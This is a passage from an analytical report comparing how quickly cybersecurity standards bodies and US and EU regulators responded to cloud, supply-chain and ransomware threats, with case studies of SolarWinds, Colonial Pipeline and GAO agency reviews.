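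On 13 December 2020, less than three months after publication, news broke that attackers had hidden malicious code in updates to SolarWinds network-management software, which many federal agencies used. Existing federal systems had the usual year to comply, but new ones had to comply from the day they went into use. T therefore fell just before the disclosure and B about nine months after it.

ISO named supply-chain risk in its main text before it named the cloud. The 2013 edition of ISO/IEC 27001 contained the supplier-agreement control described above, and ISO (2013) issued a separate guideline, ISO/IEC 27036-3, on 15 November of that year. The guideline mentions inserted malicious code and counterfeit products, according to Interoperable Europe's *ISO/IEC 27036-3:2013*, a European Commission catalogue entry.

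### Ransomware

The first known ransomware dates from December 1989, when a biologist mailed thousands of floppy disks presented as information about AIDS. The program on them scrambled file names and displayed a demand for payment to a post office box in Panama. Ransomware remained rare for a long time, partly because collecting the money was slow and risky. CryptoLocker, which appeared in September 2013, combined strong encryption with payment in bitcoin, and many criminals copied it. In May 2017 WannaCry spread by itself between computers in about 150 countries.

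This report uses September 2013 as R for ransomware. Experts had described ransomware before then, but it was a rare crime, and a standards committee could reasonably have treated it as another kind of malicious software.

*Ransomware Risk Management* (Souppaya, Barker and colleagues, 2026) lists NIST's ransomware resources. The earliest dated guide among them, from April 2020, advised companies that run other firms' computer systems on how to make and test backups. NIST then prepared a ransomware profile based on the Cybersecurity Framework. The preliminary draft, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Ransomware Risk Management* (Barker, Scarfone and colleagues, 2021), came out in June 2021, and NIST published the final version on 23 February 2022. The eight months from draft to publication were far shorter than the seven years between Revisions 4 and 5 of SP 800-53.

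The profile is a table that explains how each relevant outcome in the framework helps against ransomware and cites existing controls in SP 800-53 and ISO/IEC 27001. For instance, an inventory of physical devices helps an organisation find vulnerable machines before an attack and reinstall software afterwards. Both catalogues had included such an inventory for years.

Ransomware got a profile rather than a control of its own mainly because existing controls already covered most of the defences against it. Barker, Fisher and colleagues (2022) observe in *Ransomware Risk Management* that ransomware gets into systems by methods "common to cyberattacks more broadly". The defences are therefore ordinary: installing security updates, limiting what each account can do, training staff and keeping tested backups.

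Ransomware stands out, according to Barker and colleagues, because it threatens to stop an organisation's work immediately. The theft of credit card numbers may go unnoticed for months, but a ransomware victim has little time to restore systems, talk to customers and decide whether to pay. Organisations needed to know which of several hundred existing controls to put in place first, and a profile can identify them.

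Some controls in SP 800-53 address specific threats. In Revision 3, SC-5 covers denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm a system with traffic, and SA-12 covers supply-chain threats. NIST could have written a similar control for ransomware. But denial-of-service attacks call for some safeguards of their own, such as spare capacity and traffic filters, and it is harder to name one that only ransomware requires.

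The drawback of the quick route was that nobody has to follow the profile. NIST describes it as best practice, not as a set of legal requirements. NIST published it as an interagency report, and *Recommended Security Controls for Federal Information Systems and Organizations* (2009) explains that such reports are mandatory for federal agencies only when the budget office specifies them. However, federal agencies must apply many of the controls that the profile cites, because those controls are in SP 800-53.

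Like ISO/IEC 27017, the profile fell behind the document it was based on. It used version 1.1 of the framework, which NIST replaced with version 2.0 two years later. Souppaya and colleagues issued a draft revision of the profile in January 2025 and the final one on 11 June 2026, more than two years after version 2.0.

The 2026 profile puts more weight on decisions managers should make before an attack. It adds basic planning tips, such as settling who will make decisions and how much risk the organisation will accept. It also suggests considering insurance, planning how to communicate if email stops working, and involving suppliers in the response plan. The technical advice has changed less. Souppaya and colleagues still recommend backups that an attacker cannot reach, and repeat the 2022 remark about common methods of entry almost word for word.

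### The lags compared

In the table below, G is the first guidance from the same body, as far as the documents above show. B for SP 800-53 is one year after publication. ISO/IEC 27002 has no B because it contains only guidance.

| Hazard and text | R | G | T | B | T − R | B − R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud: SP 800-53, Revision 4 | Sept 2011 | Dec 2011 | Apr 2013 | Apr 2014 | 1 yr 7 mo | 2 yr 7 mo |
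| Cloud: ISO/IEC 27002, one sentence | Sept 2011 | Nov 2015 | late 2013 | none | about 2 yr | none |
| Cloud: ISO/IEC 27001, own control | Sept 2011 | Nov 2015 | Oct 2022 | Oct 2025 | 11 yr 1 mo | 14 yr 1 mo |
| Supply chain: SP 800-53, one control | Aug 2009 or earlier | by Apr 2015 | Aug 2009 | Aug 2010, high-impact systems only | 0 or more | 1 yr or more |
| Supply chain: SP 800-53, full family | Aug 2009 or earlier | by Apr 2015 | Sept 2020 | Sept 2021 | 11 yr 1 mo or more | 12 yr 1 mo or more |
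| Supply chain: ISO/IEC 27001, one control | Aug 2009 or earlier | Nov 2013 | late 2013 | Oct 2015 | about 4 yr or more | about 6 yr or more |
| Ransomware: SP 800-53 and ISO/IEC 27001 | Sept 2013 | by Apr 2020 (NIST) | no control by Dec 2026 | none | over 13 yr, unfinished | unfinished |

T is defined as the first mention, so when a text has two entries, only the earlier one counts. The SP 800-53 entry for the supply-chain family and the ISO/IEC 27001 entry for the cloud control are included because they mark the first full treatment. The ransomware entry uses a stricter test than the others, since only a dedicated control counts and a passing mention in the guidance does not.

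The supply-chain figures start from August 2009, when NIST published SA-12. NIST must have recognised the hazard by then, so this is the latest possible recognition date (R). SA-12's lag is zero only because it is measured from its own publication date, so it doesn't show that NIST acted quickly.

Other recognition dates give very different results.

| Event | Earlier R | R used above | Later R |
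|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud control in ISO/IEC 27001 (Oct 2022) | Amazon's storage service, Mar 2006: 16 yr 7 mo | 11 yr 1 mo | ISO/IEC 27017, Nov 2015: 6 yr 11 mo |
| Supply-chain family in SP 800-53 (Sept 2020) | Thompson's lecture, Aug 1984: 36 yr 1 mo | 11 yr 1 mo | SolarWinds disclosure, Dec 2020: 3 months early |
| Ransomware profile (Feb 2022) | First known case, Dec 1989: 32 yr 2 mo | 8 yr 5 mo | WannaCry, May 2017: 4 yr 9 mo |

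The 1984 date refers to a published lecture in which the programmer Ken Thompson showed how someone could alter a compiler, the tool that turns source code into a working program, to secretly insert a back door. NIST added its new supply-chain controls 36 years after that lecture, but before the SolarWinds disclosure in December 2020. Neither date is a very sensible starting point for measuring the delay, because few organisations in 1984 bought software through the kind of supply chain that the controls address, and by December 2020 NIST had been publishing on the subject for more than a decade.

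The later date for cloud computing is harder to dismiss because ISO's committees must have known about the hazard. ISO had published a standard on cloud security by November 2015, but it took almost seven more years to add cloud security to its main list of controls.

### Early mentions, late requirements

ISO and NIST mentioned the cloud and the supply chain, respectively, before they covered them in detail. ISO added cloud services to ISO/IEC 27002 within about two years, but only in one sentence, and NIST's first supply-chain control left the safeguards blank. Fuller treatment took about eleven years in each case. The two figures match to the month, but this is a coincidence that depends on the choice of R. The waits were long for a similar reason. Each body published a 2013 edition that covered the hazard only lightly or only for some systems, then published no other edition for at least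 seven years.

A short entry can still be useful because auditors and customers can cite it, but it may also make the problem look solved. Anyone checking in 2015 whether SP 800-53 covered supply-chain attacks would have found a control for them, but might not have noticed that most federal systems were exempt from it.

Separate guidance filled part of the gap. ISO/IEC 27017 came out almost seven years before ISO/IEC 27001 gained a cloud control, and NIST SP 800-161 came out more than five years before SP 800-53 gained a supply-chain family. Ransomware still has separate guidance but no control or family of its own.

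The kind of hazard may explain the difference. Cloud services and supply-chain attacks both involve other organisations' equipment, software and staff. Most of the older controls dealt with an organisation's own systems, so the committees had to write new ones. Ransomware attacks an organisation's own systems in familiar ways.

WannaCry made ransomware notorious in May 2017, ten months before ISO began revising ISO/IEC 27002 and more than three years before NIST published Revision 5. Both bodies therefore had the chance to add a ransomware control, but neither did. This makes the first explanation more likely than timing, even though the ransomware profile came out just as both catalogues had finished a revision. Public records of the committees' discussions would be better evidence.

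Three cases are too few to give a typical lag, and these three are not independent. Both ISO entries from 2013 appeared in the same round of revision, and Revision 4 of SP 800-53 covered both cloud computing and supply chains. If ISO had started its next revision two years earlier, the cloud control and every other control new in 2022 would probably have appeared sooner. The lags therefore reflect the two organisations' publication schedules at least as much as the difficulty of each hazard.

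The cases also can't show whether NIST is generally faster than ISO. NIST mentioned the cloud in its main catalogue a few months before ISO did, but ISO's 2013 supply-chain control applied to certified organisations of every kind, while NIST's applied only to high-impact federal systems until Revision 5. A fair comparison would need to cover many more hazards and fix the date each was recognised before checking when the standards changed.

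## How fast did regulators of health care, energy and finance respond to the same threats?

In May 2021, ransomware shut down the largest fuel pipeline in the United States, and within three weeks the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) had imposed cybersecurity duties on pipeline operators. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) has regulated the security of electronic health records since 2003, and its rule still doesn't mention ransomware. Unlike ISO and NIST, both agencies can penalise organisations that disobey them, so enforcement power doesn't explain why TSA responded faster than HHS.

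### Health records

The Security Rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) requires hospitals, doctors, insurers and their contractors to analyse their own risks and to protect records against "reasonably anticipated threats or hazards". The Department of Health and Human Services kept the 2003 wording as generic as possible so that organisations could choose their own technology, according to its *HIPAA Security Rule to Strengthen the Cybersecurity of Electronic Protected Health Information* (2025), a proposal to rewrite the rule. The rule's definition of malicious software gives only one example, a virus.

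HHS dealt with ransomware by reading these words broadly. Hogan Lovells' *HHS Issues New Guidance on Ransomware and HIPAA* dates the guidance to 11 July 2016, two years and ten months after the recognition date used above for ransomware. A government report had estimated 4,000 attacks a day since early 2016, up from 1,000 a day in 2015.

HHS's *FACT SHEET* argues in three steps that existing rules cover ransomware. Ransomware is malicious software, so the duties to guard against such software and train staff to spot it apply, as does the duty to keep a backup plan. An infection is also a "security incident", so the organisation must follow its response procedures. Finally, attackers who encrypt records have taken control of them and so have "acquired" them, which makes the attack a presumed breach. Unless the organisation can show a low probability that the attack compromised the records,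 it must notify the patients and HHS, and also the media if more than 500 people are affected.

The third step was the most debatable, because an attacker can encrypt files without looking at them. Healthcare Innovation's *HHS OCR Issues Guidance on Ransomware Attacks and HIPAA Breaches* quotes a letter in which Representatives Hurd and Lieu called for swift notification when an attack prevents care, but thought it "may be unnecessary" when patient safety is unaffected. HHS chose to presume a breach unless an organisation could rebut that with evidence about the malware.

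This route needed no proposal, comment period or new compliance date, but it could not add duties. HHS conceded that the rule does not expressly require organisations to update the built-in software of network devices. They were supposed to discover that need through their own risk analysis, but HHS audits in 2016 and 2017 found that only 14% of the health care organisations examined were substantially meeting the risk analysis requirement.

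Courts can also reject a regulator's broad reading of a rule. The HIPAA Security Rule requires "a mechanism" for encrypting records, and HHS penalised the M.D. Anderson Cancer Center in Texas after the loss of unencrypted devices. In 2021 a federal appeals court sided with the hospital, holding that the rule doesn't specify how effective the mechanism must be. The case didn't involve ransomware, but HHS cites the decision as one reason for rewriting the rule.

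HHS may amend the rule up to once every 12 months but last did so in 2013, when it made few changes because it believed organisations understood their obligations. The January 2025 proposal would require encryption, multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password) and an inventory of equipment, with limited exceptions. It would also widen the definition of malicious software. Ransomware would fit the new definition but isn't among the examples HHS lists, which are viruses, worms, Trojan horses, spyware and some adware, although HHS reports in the same document that ransomware attacks rose by 264% between 2018 and 2023.

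HHS estimates that the rule would have an annualised cost of about $2.25 billion for regulated organisations, and would pay for itself if it reduced the number of people affected by breaches by 7% to 16%. The proposal drew nearly 5,000 comments, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Feds push back HIPAA security rule overhaul to July 2027*. McDermott's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (2026) reports that the government has reclassified the revision as a "long-term action" and moved the expected date of final action from May 2026 to July 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026) notes that the revision also no longer appears on the 2026 Agency Rule List, but takes the new date as a sign that HHS has not abandoned it.

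HHS's *HIPAA Security Rule NPRM* confirms that the current rule stays in force until then. If HHS meets the July 2027 date and keeps the proposed timetable, organisations will have to comply from about March 2028, fourteen and a half years after the recognition date.

### Medical devices

In 2008, university researchers showed they could reprogram an implanted defibrillator by radio. That year is a reasonable recognition date for medical device hacking, although the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves the devices, had published narrower advice in 2005 about commercial software in networked equipment. In 2013, the Mayo Clinic hired ethical hackers to test 40 devices, and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) reports that they got into every one.

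The FDA issued fuller guidance in October 2014, recommending that manufacturers consider cybersecurity when they design a device and describe its safeguards when they apply to sell it. Manufacturers could use another approach if it satisfied the law.

In December 2022, Congress made cybersecurity an explicit legal requirement for medical devices, using a large spending act to add section 524B to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The section took effect 90 days later, in March 2023. It covers devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. Applicants must submit a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after sale, supply security updates, and list the device's software components. The FDA said that until October 2023 it would generally not refuse applications solely because they lacked this information.

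Section 524B remains in force. It requires manufacturers to keep looking for new vulnerabilities, so it doesn't depend on a list of attacks. But it applies when a manufacturer seeks permission to sell a new or substantially changed device, and hospitals may keep older equipment for many years. In a 2021 survey that HHS cites, 73% of health care cybersecurity professionals reported having outdated operating systems.

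### Electricity

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) drafts reliability standards for the US power grid and puts them to an industry vote. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees the grid, can order a standard on a given subject and can approve the result or send it back, but it can't correct the text itself.

FERC's *Revised Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standards* (2016) traces the supply-chain standard to two malware campaigns that the Department of Homeland Security described in 2014. In one, attackers infected the installation files that industrial control software suppliers offered to customers. FERC proposed a standard in July 2015, received 34 sets of comments, held a conference in January 2016 and issued its order in July 2016.

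Most commenters opposed a mandatory standard. Trade associations argued that the malware had struck products customers already had, and that no supply-chain problem had ever disturbed the grid. Utilities said they had little power over their suppliers and might delay upgrades if each purchase exposed them to penalties. Others thought existing standards were adequate or voluntary guidelines would work better. FERC replied that the attacks had exploited suppliers' decisions about how to deliver updates and how much remote access to build into their products. It also promised that utilities would not be liable for suppliers' mistakes beyond the controls the standard required.

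FERC told NERC to write a standard that made each utility adopt a plan with four objectives:

- checking that software comes from its stated publisher and that nobody has altered it
- recording and controlling suppliers' remote access
- considering security when planning and buying systems
- writing security terms into future contracts

It cited NIST's supply-chain guidance for examples of controls but didn't require any of them.

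NERC had asked for at least two years to write the standard, and FERC gave it one. Energy Central's *FERC orders major changes in CIP-013*, a practitioner's blog post, calls this "lightning fast by NERC standards", because the ballots and comment periods for a new cybersecurity standard usually take a year by themselves. Commissioner Cheryl LaFleur agreed that the threat was real but dissented, because the four objectives had not appeared in the 2015 proposal and nobody had been able to comment on them. She argued that a rushed standard might be flawed, and that FERC would then have to send it back to NERC and wait again.

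FERC's *Supply Chain Risk Management Reliability Standards* (2018) approved the main standard, CIP-013-1, and related changes to two others. The final rule closely followed a proposal from that January (FERC, 2018). According to Hunton's *FERC Adopts Supply Chain Risk Management Reliability Standards*, the standards were to start in the first calendar quarter beginning at least 18 months after the rule took effect, which meant July 2020. FERC then allowed three more months because of the pandemic, so compliance became mandatory on 1 October 2020, more than four years after the original order.

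The approved standards had gaps, and FERC immediately ordered NERC, over its objections, to extend them to the systems that control and monitor electronic access to important grid equipment. FERC's *Order No. 912* (2025) found further gaps and gave NERC 18 months, until March 2027, to fill them with new or modified standards. ReliabilityFirst's *Regulatory Affairs news highlights* (2025) lists two, one in how well utilities' plans identify and respond to supplier risks and the other in how the standards apply to other equipment on the same protected networks.

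### Pipelines

Colonial Pipeline carries nearly half of the fuel used on the US East Coast. On 7 May 2021 it shut down its pipeline after ransomware infected its office computers. Filling stations across the Southeast ran short of petrol before the pipeline restarted five days later.

TSA had been responsible for pipeline security since 2001 but had relied on voluntary guidelines. A federal statute allows it to skip notice and comment when it must act immediately to protect transport. TSA issued its first security directive under this power on 27 May. The directive required operators of critical pipelines to report incidents to the government within 12 hours, appoint a cybersecurity coordinator who was always available, and compare their practices with the voluntary guidelines.

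A second directive, issued in July 2021, required specific protections against ransomware and other known threats, a recovery plan and a review of each operator's network design. TSA classified the text as sensitive, so outside specialists could not openly examine it. Operators objected that many of the measures and deadlines suited office computers better than the equipment, some of it decades old, that runs pumps and valves. Installing an update may mean stopping that equipment, and an untested update can cause a failure.

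TSA accepted much of this criticism. In May 2022 it extended the reporting deadline to 24 hours, and that July it replaced the second directive with a public version that sets required outcomes. An operator must now separate its office and control networks so that the pipeline can keep running if attackers compromise one of them. It must also control access, monitor for intrusions and install updates according to risk. The operator proposes its own measures in a plan, which TSA approves and can then enforce.

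The directives expire unless TSA renews them, and it was still renewing them in 2025. TSA proposed a permanent rule for pipelines and railways in November 2024, three and a half years after the attack. The emergency power let TSA act sooner at the start, but the agency still had to go through ordinary rulemaking to make the requirements permanent.

### Finance

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) covers banks, insurers, investment firms and most other financial companies. European supervisors had become concerned that many firms depended on the same few cloud suppliers, which financial regulators had no direct power to inspect. No single disaster prompted the law. The European Banking Authority issued recommendations on cloud outsourcing in December 2017. In April 2019, it and the EU's insurance and securities markets agencies advised the European Commission to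 create a system to oversee critical suppliers.

The European Commission proposed the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) in September 2020. The EU adopted it in December 2022, and it has applied since 17 January 2025. It requires financial firms to keep a register of their technology contracts, report major incidents, test their systems and have a plan for leaving any supplier that supports a critical function. These duties cover failures as well as attacks.

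DORA also gives the three European agencies authority over the suppliers themselves. The agencies can designate a supplier as critical, demand information, inspect its premises and make recommendations. The recommendations aren't binding, but a supplier that refuses to provide information or admit inspectors can face daily penalties of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. As a last resort, national regulators can order financial firms to stop using the supplier. In November 2025 the agencies published their first list of critical suppliers, with 19 companies including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

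FERC could not regulate suppliers because its statute covers only the owners, operators and users of the grid. CIP-013 therefore reaches suppliers through their contracts with utilities, which had complained that they lacked bargaining power. DORA took years to legislate, but it dealt with that problem directly.

### Why pipelines took weeks

The table below gives the dates of recognition (R), first naming (T) and compulsory compliance (B). The last column counts from the event or advice that prompted the regulator to act.

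| Case | R | T | B | B − R | Prompt to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health records: ransomware | Sept 2013 | none by Dec 2026 | none | over 13 yr, unfinished | unfinished |
| Medical devices: hacking | 2008 | Dec 2022 | Mar 2023 | about 15 yr | no single prompt |
| Electricity: supply chain | Aug 2009 or earlier | Oct 2018 | Oct 2020 | 11 yr 2 mo or more | 2014 alerts: about 6 yr |
| Pipelines: ransomware | Sept 2013 | July 2021 | July 2021 | 7 yr 10 mo | Colonial attack: 11 weeks |
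| Finance: cloud | Sept 2011 | Dec 2022 | Jan 2025 | 13 yr 4 mo | 2019 advice: 5 yr 9 mo |

The pipeline figures refer to the second directive, which required protection against ransomware. Even for pipelines, nearly eight years passed between recognition of the hazard and a binding rule. TSA reacted quickly to a disaster but had been no quicker than other regulators to act on a known hazard.

DORA has legal force, but the EU took nearly as long to require specific attention to cloud services as ISO did with ISO/IEC 27001. Until then, the EU, like ISO, had relied on general outsourcing rules and separate guidance.

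Rulemaking can be slow even after a visible disaster. In February 2024, ransomware struck Change Healthcare, which processes claims for much of the US health system. The attack exposed the data of about 190 million people and interrupted payments to hospitals and pharmacies across the country. HHS published its proposed revision within eleven months, but the revision still isn't final almost three years after the attack. HHS had to use ordinary rulemaking, whereas TSA could issue a directive.

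Emergency powers alone don't ensure a fast response. TSA had them for nearly twenty years but still relied on voluntary guidelines for pipelines as ransomware became a common crime. It used the powers on pipelines only after the Colonial Pipeline attack forced it to act. The legal test for using such powers also matters, since courts have repeatedly blocked OSHA's emergency standards.

LaFleur's dissent suggests that preparation can also save time. In 2014, FERC ordered a standard on physical attacks against the grid without first asking for public comment, and approved the finished text about eight months later. LaFleur attributes this speed to earlier discussions with NERC and the industry, which led to a clear and limited request. But the industry also had a recent attack to focus on, because gunmen had disabled a large Californian substation in April 2013. The supply-chain order followed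 no domestic disaster and, in LaFleur's view, too little discussion.

The fastest method available to HHS was to interpret its existing rules broadly, and this would have worked without a disaster. HHS could do this because the rules already required backups, staff training and protection from malicious software. FERC could not have done the same as easily for supply chains, because it had concluded that its existing standards left a gap.

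### What the quick responses got wrong

TSA's main mistake was prescribing measures before it knew enough about the equipment they would affect. It replaced the measures after a year, which is quick by regulatory standards, but by then operators had spent time complying with them or negotiating alternatives. Secrecy probably made the errors harder to catch. A short comment period might have exposed some of the errors, but it would have left pipelines without compulsory safeguards for a few more weeks or months.

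FERC's haste is harder to judge. In its 2015 proposal, FERC warned that requiring utilities only to "have a plan" would not be enough, and that the standard should identify specific controls. In its 2016 order, it dropped that demand and asked for a plan with four objectives. Nine years later, it found that the standards didn't do enough to ensure the quality of those plans. This supports LaFleur's complaint that the flexibility was really a lack of guidance. But NERC opposed the first extension that FERC ordered in 2018, so consulting NERC more would probably not have put that extension in the original text.

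FERC also modelled its first objective closely on the attacks of 2014, in which customers could have detected the altered files by checking where they came from and whether anyone had changed them. The malicious SolarWinds updates, discovered ten weeks after CIP-013 took effect, carried the company's genuine digital signature, so a utility that checked it would have concluded that the software was authentic.

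TSA and HHS have since moved in opposite directions. TSA first prescribed specific measures, then switched to requiring outcomes because operators could not apply the measures sensibly. HHS now wants to prescribe more than its original, flexible requirements did, because too many organisations took the flexibility to mean they could do nothing. TSA's approach depends on officials reviewing and approving each operator's plan, which is feasible for the roughly one hundred pipeline operators that TSA designated as critical. HHS could not do the same for the more than 1.8 million organisations it estimates its rule covers.

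## Did it matter that the text did not name the threat?

A standard that never mentions a threat may still protect the organisations that follow it. Defenders of slow revision usually argue that general controls already deal with most new attacks, so the omission does little harm. This is mostly true for ransomware, but not when attackers steal data as well as encrypting it. The evidence is weaker for the opposite claim, that naming a hazard makes people act on it. Most US civilian agencies did almost nothing about supply-chain risk for years after NIST told them how to manage it.

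When an attack succeeds despite a standard, the failure may lie in one of three places:

- **Coverage gap:** nothing in the text addresses the hazard.
- **Compliance gap:** the text addresses the hazard, but organisations don't follow it.
- **Effectiveness gap:** organisations follow the text and the attack succeeds anyway.

The absorption lag bears only on the coverage gap.

### Ransomware and the older controls

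In a typical attack, criminals enter with a stolen password or through a flaw in software the victim has not updated. They spread to other machines, copy valuable files, encrypt the originals and demand money. The table below draws on the older ISO/IEC 27001 controls that Barker and colleagues cite in their 2022 profile.

| Step of the attack | Older control | What it does | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
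| Entry through a software flaw | Security updates | Closes the flaw | Flaws the software's maker doesn't know about |
| Entry with a stolen password | Access control, staff training | Makes theft less likely and, with a second proof of identity, makes the password insufficient | Staff whom attackers trick into approving a login |
| Spread to other machines | Limited account rights, separate networks | Confines the attacker to part of the system | Attackers who obtain an administrator's account |
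| Theft of files | Monitoring | May reveal the transfer in time to cut the connection | Files that leave before anyone notices |
| Encryption | Tested backups | Let the victim restore files without paying | Backups that the attacker can also reach |
| Disruption | Recovery plans | Shorten the stoppage | Plans stored only on the encrypted machines |
| Threat to publish stolen files | None of these | | The files are already gone |

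Updates and access limits help most because they work before the attacker has taken anything. Monitoring can also help, since attackers often wait between planting malicious code and running it. Separate networks limit the damage from attacks that get through, which is why TSA now requires pipeline operators to have them.

Backups are the main defence against attackers who encrypt data. The outcome in NIST's framework is that organisations make, maintain and test backups. A company could do all of that with copies on its main network, which would survive a failed disk but not an attacker who deletes them. Barker and colleagues add that backups and a copy of the response plan should be kept offline. Here naming the threat improved the advice by adding a few words that the general control lacked.

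The older controls are weakest against double extortion, in which attackers demand one payment to restore the files and another to keep them private. Backups do not help with the second demand. The 2022 profile calls tools that prevent data leaks important, but it cites the same controls for them as in the row above, which covers adequate storage and computing capacity. This is probably a copying error, but a reader who followed the references would have planned capacity instead of preventing leaks.

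In the 2026 edition, Barker and colleagues dropped the row on leaks. Backups are now the only item under data security, and theft comes up mainly under monitoring and response, such as in the advice to cut connections while files are still being stolen. In 2022, ISO added a control on preventing data leaks, but it was not specific to ransomware. The coverage gap was therefore small for encryption and larger for theft, and a new control with "ransomware" in its title would not necessarily have closed it.

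### What 23 agencies did with supply-chain guidance

NIST published guidance dedicated to supply-chain risk more than five years before the end of 2020, and the White House budget office ordered agencies to manage the risk more than four years before then. If naming a hazard drives action, US agencies should have been well prepared for supply-chain attacks by 2020. GAO's *Federal Agencies Need to Take Urgent Action to Manage Supply Chain Risks* (2020) examined what 23 civilian agencies had done, including most of the large departments but not Defense.

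GAO chose seven practices from NIST's guidance that it considered foundational and checked the choice with NIST officials. Between December 2018 and October 2020, it compared each agency's policies, procedures and other documents with criteria for each practice and interviewed officials about what it found.

| Practice | Fully in place | Partly | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive oversight | 3 | 2 | 18 |
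| Agency-wide strategy | 1 | 4 | 18 |
| Way to identify and document supply chains | 3 | 1 | 19 |
| Agency-wide risk assessments | 0 | 0 | 23 |
| Review of suppliers before buying | 6 | 0 | 17 |
| Security requirements for suppliers | 0 | 2 | 21 |
| Checks for counterfeit or tampered products | 3 | 0 | 20 |

Of the 23 agencies, 14 had none of the seven practices in place, even in part. Across all the agencies, 16 of a possible 161 practices (seven for each agency) were fully in place, or 10%. The best performer had four fully in place.

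Eleven agencies said they were waiting for federal guidance before adopting at least some practices. Several were waiting for guidance from the Federal Acquisition Security Council, a cross-agency body that Congress created in 2018. GAO replied that they already had usable guidance from NIST. The prospect of a more specific text gave agencies a reason to postpone using the one they had, much as plans for separate cloud standards helped keep a cloud control out of ISO's catalogue. Another agency decided that it had too few systems needing protection to justify a programme.

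The figures may understate what agencies were doing, because GAO looked for documented, agency-wide arrangements. Six agencies said they had executive oversight but could not demonstrate it. One agency put security terms into contracts case by case, which GAO did not count as a set of requirements for suppliers.

The review also has no comparison group, so nobody knows how many agencies would have acted without NIST's guidance. It shows that naming a hazard isn't enough, but it can't show that naming has no effect. And most federal systems were still exempt from the supply-chain control in SP 800-53.

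GAO's criticism did not produce quick results either. D'Souza (2021) told Congress in *Federal Agencies Need to Implement Recommendations to Manage Supply Chain Risks* that six of the 23 agencies had sent updates by May 2021 and that none had fully carried out GAO's recommendations. The Defense Department did better in a later GAO review, *DOD Needs to Fully Implement Foundational Practices to Manage Supply Chain Risks* (2023), with four practices fully in place and three partly. The department had two and a half more years than the civilian agencies, so the comparison may be unfair to them.

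### Would the missing practices have stopped SolarWinds?

GAO published its review on 15 December 2020, two days after news of the SolarWinds compromise broke. According to GAO's *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022), Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service had been inside SolarWinds' network since as early as January 2019. It hid a back door in an update to the company's Orion software, which nearly 18,000 customers received. The attackers went further into far fewer networks, including those of at least nine federal agencies and more than 100 companies.

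GAO's head, Gene Dodaro, told a congressional hearing that it was impossible to know whether GAO's recommendations would have prevented the attack, but that they "certainly would have led to an earlier discovery", according to The Record's *Cybersecurity Failings Get Top Billing Among Lawmakers and Federal Watchdogs*. The recommendations also included a White House cybersecurity coordinator.

That confidence is hard to justify. One of the three agencies that earned full marks for detecting tampered products relied on visual inspection of new purchases, which cannot reveal malicious code in a software update. The update also carried SolarWinds' genuine digital signature. A review of SolarWinds as a supplier might have found weaknesses in how it built its software, but questions about foreign ownership or factory locations would probably not have raised concerns about a Texas company. The practices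 would have been more useful after the attack, because an agency with good supplier records could have found its copies of Orion sooner.

An older and more general control would have worked better. Senator Ron Wyden asked the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian federal networks, whether firewalls could have defeated the attack. CISA (2021) agreed that a firewall blocking all outgoing internet connections "would have neutralized the malware", which had to contact the attackers' server for instructions. CISA had seen victims with such firewalls, and the attackers got no further on their networks.

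NIST already advised organisations to block all traffic they didn't need, and SolarWinds' chief executive had told Wyden's office that Orion didn't need to contact unknown servers. Agencies that could have blocked these connections and didn't had failed to follow existing advice on ordinary network security. CISA cautioned that blocking doesn't work against every intrusion and that some agencies may be unable to do it. CISA had also long recommended that agencies divide up their internal networks, but it had no figures on how many had done so.

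CISA's letter also casts doubt on Dodaro's claim about earlier discovery. CISA said that defenders had no known warning signs to look for during the intrusions, and that it knew of no agency or company whose tools for spotting unusual network behaviour would have caught them.

A wider comparison also favours general controls. In *Closing the Chain*, Hamer, Hines and colleagues (2025) studied 106 reports on the SolarWinds, Log4j and XZ Utils cases. Log4j involved a flaw in a widely used piece of free software. In the XZ Utils case, an attacker won the trust of a volunteer project and inserted a back door. The researchers matched the attackers' methods to 73 security tasks drawn from ten supply-chain frameworks, including NIST's. The three highest-scoring tasks were limiting access by job role, monitoring systems and protecting network boundaries, none of which is specific to supply chains.

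They also identified three useful tasks missing from all ten frameworks, including support for the open-source projects that companies depend on, so an organisation that did everything in all ten would still have been exposed. The rankings are based on judgements about which task counters which method, not on a comparison of organisations that did and didn't perform the tasks, and the three cases were chosen partly because they were well known.

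The SolarWinds attackers also used a standard defence to get in. Prompt updating protects against ransomware, but here the update contained the back door, so a customer who skipped it would have been safer. Industrial Cyber's *CISA, FBI, ODNI release recommended practice guide for software customers* quotes a National Security Agency warning that such attacks undermine trust in patching. General controls can't be relied on to cover a new hazard that exploits one of them.

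### Cyber Essentials and insurance claims

The best-known evidence that a general baseline reduces incidents comes from Cyber Essentials, a certification scheme the UK government launched in 2014. It requires five basic controls: firewalls, secure settings, access control, malware protection and prompt security updates. It recommends backups but doesn't require them.

In October 2024 the cybersecurity minister, Feryal Clark, said organisations with Cyber Essentials certification were 92% less likely to make a claim on their insurance. Her speech, the UK government's *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, presents this as proof that the scheme works. CyberSmart, a company that sells certification, gives an earlier official figure of 80% fewer claims in its summary, *Key takeaways from the Cyber Essentials impact evaluation report* (2024).

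"Proof" is too strong, because careful firms select themselves. By February 2024 just over 31,000 of more than 5 million eligible organisations held a certificate, fewer than 1%, as The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* points out. Firms that volunteer for a security scheme probably pay more attention to security in the first place. Unless the insurers compared firms that were otherwise alike, the figure mixes two things:

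observed claims ratio = effect of the controls × difference that existed anyway

A 92% reduction means that certified firms made 0.08 times as many claims as other firms. Suppose they would have made only a quarter as many even without the scheme. The ratio due to the controls would then be 0.08 ÷ 0.25 = 0.32, a reduction of 68%. For selection to explain the whole result, certified firms would have had to be less than a twelfth as likely as other firms to claim without the scheme. With the older figure of 80%, a fifth as likely would be enough.

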